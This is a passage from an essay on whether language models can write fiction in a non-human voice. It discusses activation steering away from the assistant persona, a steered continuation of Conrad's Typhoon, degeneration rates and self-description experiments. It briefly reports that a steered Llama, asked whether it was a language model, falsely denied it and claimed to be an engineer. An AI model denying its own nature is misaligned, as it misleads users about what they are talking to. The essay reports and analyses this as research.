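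A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes it as "esoteric, poetic prose, regardless of the prompt". As a meeting facilitator, Gemma wrote, "I am the echo of a thousand silences yearning to be bridged". As a statistician, it wrote about whether language models can "taste the bitter tang of a Type II error" (missing a real effect).

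This style shares stock images with model-written fiction and New Age writing. Lu and colleagues print five steered replies from Llama, in which it plays a researcher, a planner, a moderator, an engineer and an economist. All five mention a dance or a dancer, and "tapestry", "symphony" and "whispers" each appear in four. The selection may favour striking cases, but the imagery overlaps heavily with what critics found in DeepSeek-R1's fiction. The "symphony of the spheres" in one reply goes back to an ancient idea about the music of the planets, and cosmic tapestries are common in New Age writing.

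The method gives little reason to expect a less human voice, even without the assistant persona. Averaging hundreds of characters removes much of what is peculiar to each and leaves what they share, which may be little more than playing a part. Anthropic similarly suggests that the prose may be the extreme of "average role-playing". The mysticism could also come from the choice of roles, since another model helped draw up the list and it includes an oracle, a bard and a leviathan. Repeating the experiment with only ordinary occupations, such as plumber, nurse and bus driver, would test this.

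The axis seems to exist before any tuning. When Lu and colleagues added the assistant direction to base models and had them complete "My job is to", the answers shifted towards therapists and consultants and away from spiritual callings. The contrast between a sensible adviser and a mystic was evidently already in human writing, and post-training used it.

The mystical voice is a depicted one, and it is poor fiction because a judge and an engineer end up sounding alike. It passes one part of the test for a voice from the model's own standpoint, since the prose changed when researchers changed the model's workings, but it fails the other parts. When the steered Llama was asked whether it was a large language model, its reply was a false denial and a claim to be an engineer.

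Steering may still be useful to novelists. In ordinary conversations, requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end. This suggests that the assistant character conflicts with fiction in a distinctive voice, and that a small amount of steering could help a model stay in the voice a writer asks for. Lu and colleagues didn't test the quality of fiction.

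### A storm that feeds on its own output

A November 2026 art installation used steering on a continuous story. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the opening paragraph of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* (1902) and had it continue indefinitely from its own latest passages, to see when the text would become "increasingly alien and unwieldy".

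Cayley, a literary artist, rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from calm to hurricane on the Beaufort scale of wind speed. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations on calm and stormy paragraphs. At each step the model wrote several continuations with different amounts of steering, and a small program that estimated storminess from the activations kept the one closest to the storminess of Conrad's text at that point. When Cayley rated passages without their context, his ratings correlated with the intended level at 0.88 for steered passages, compared with 0.29 when the researchers only described the weather in the prompt.

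When steered toward the storm at full strength, the model writes in fragments: "Tendons ripped apart, wrists cracking joints loose, ankles buckling knees." An AI judge classed 58% of the steered passages as degenerate, but it also classed 50% of the unsteered passages that way. Much of the strangeness therefore comes from the loop in which the model continues its own text. The model wrote a clean passage 82% of the time when the context was clean, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate passages. Errors accumulate much as they do at a high sampling temperature.

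Most of the "alien" material has a recognizable origin. Sometimes the story shifts to stock fantasy, with characters called Kael and Lyra under twin moons. When the researchers removed the instructions about the cast, the most common characters from outside the story were Marlow (who narrates several of Conrad's other works), Chang, and Wang Lung (the farmer in Pearl Buck's novel *The Good Earth*). Other passages repeat the word "sailors" until the text ends.

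The most distinctive passages are the ones where a refusal and a crisis hotline number replace the storm. Few human novelists would do this by accident, and it reveals something about how the developers trained the model. But the wording is that of a customer-service script, and it doesn't express a view of that training.

Models differ widely in how much steering they can take before their text breaks down. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applied the same relative strength to three models, pushing each towards one pole of a pair of opposed concepts. It flagged 47% of Qwen's responses as degenerate, 19% of Llama's and 2% of Gemma's. Pushing towards the other pole did less damage to all three. Wei and colleagues cut the number of degenerate passages to between a third and a half by rejecting bad candidates, but the story then followed Conrad's storm less closely.

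### Can recombination leave the human range?

None of these attempts produced a clear non-human voice. A sceptic would say none could, because a model trained on human text can only recombine human voices. *The Infra-Human* makes a sympathetic version of this argument about GPT-3, describing the model's writing as human, and "more numerously human" than any single person's.

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compared a version of Google's early model BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one also trained on about 7,000 novels. They found that fiction particularly affects how a model invents plausible people. BERT fills in missing words and doesn't write stories, so this is only indirect evidence about the voices of current models.

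New combinations can be very unlike their sources, which weakens the sceptic's premise. Suppose a style consists of 20 habits, each of which a writer either has or lacks. There are then 1,048,576 possible styles, and a library of 100,000 authors contains fewer than a tenth of them. A model that freely mixed these human habits would usually write in a style that no author in the library had used.

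Next-token training, however, teaches a model which writing habits occur together, so it doesn't encourage mixing them freely. An ideal base model would reproduce the existing combinations in their existing proportions. Reinforcement learning is more likely to produce a non-human voice, because it rewards text for scoring well and not for resembling a document. It could lead a model to write often in a style that almost nobody uses, and GPT-5's empty similes may be an accidental example.

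Recombination can produce a new voice, but a style nobody has used before is not necessarily non-human. Joyce's style was new when he first wrote in it. A model can fairly easily leave the "human range" if that means everything people have written, but so can any original novelist. If the range includes everything people could write, a model would have to produce something that no person could compose even on purpose, and it is hard to think of readable fiction that would qualify.

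### Something of its own to write from

The better argument for a non-human voice is that a language model is in a position no human writer has been in. It has no body, its developers run many copies of it at once, and by default it keeps no memory of one conversation in the next. A model might therefore have something of its own to write from, even if its words are borrowed, as nearly all of a human novelist's words are.

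Smith spent less than a minute adjusting Claude Opus 4.7's instructions to try to get a narrator like the one in Sheila Heti's *According to Alice*, a 2023 New Yorker story that Heti made from a chatbot's answers to her questions. Claude's narrator says that it doesn't live anywhere in particular, and that "when nobody is talking to me I am not anywhere at all". It adds that this sounds sad but isn't, because it doesn't notice.

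The passage is charming as a depicted voice, and more accurate than the steered Llama's account of itself. But its faux-naive manner comes from Heti's Alice, and its facts are available in any article about chatbots, so a person who had read one could have written the same passage. Smith found it "too tethered to the truth" to match Alice, who makes up her own reality.

The program that wrote *1 the Road* (2018) had more to work with than facts about itself. Ross Goodwin connected it to a camera and a microphone on a Cadillac and drove from New York to New Orleans while it wrote time-stamped captions. Bornfree, in *Artificial Fiction*, admires the line "the sun doesn't need to be started", which seems to compare the sun with the car. That comparison may be Bornfree's more than the program's, but the book at least draws on a stream of input that no human narrator had. Bornfree asks whether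 the book shows the machine's unconscious or ours, and allows that it may be an awkward mixture of both.

Bornfree also suggests that if people form a sense of self through the stories they tell, AI might form one the same way. A model without lasting memory would lose its story when the conversation ended, unless developers stored the story or trained later models on it. Models trained on it would have a tradition of machine-written fiction to draw on, but it would be even harder to tell whether a model was describing its own situation or repeating an earlier model's description.

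Steering offers a way to separate the two. Researchers could shift a model's activations in some direction at moments they choose, without mentioning it in the prompt, and ask each time for a few lines by a narrator in the model's own position. If they steered it towards storms and the narrator wrote about storms, that would show only that steering works. If the narrator described an outside interference much more often with steering than without it, the description would match something in the model's workings that it could not have learned from any document.
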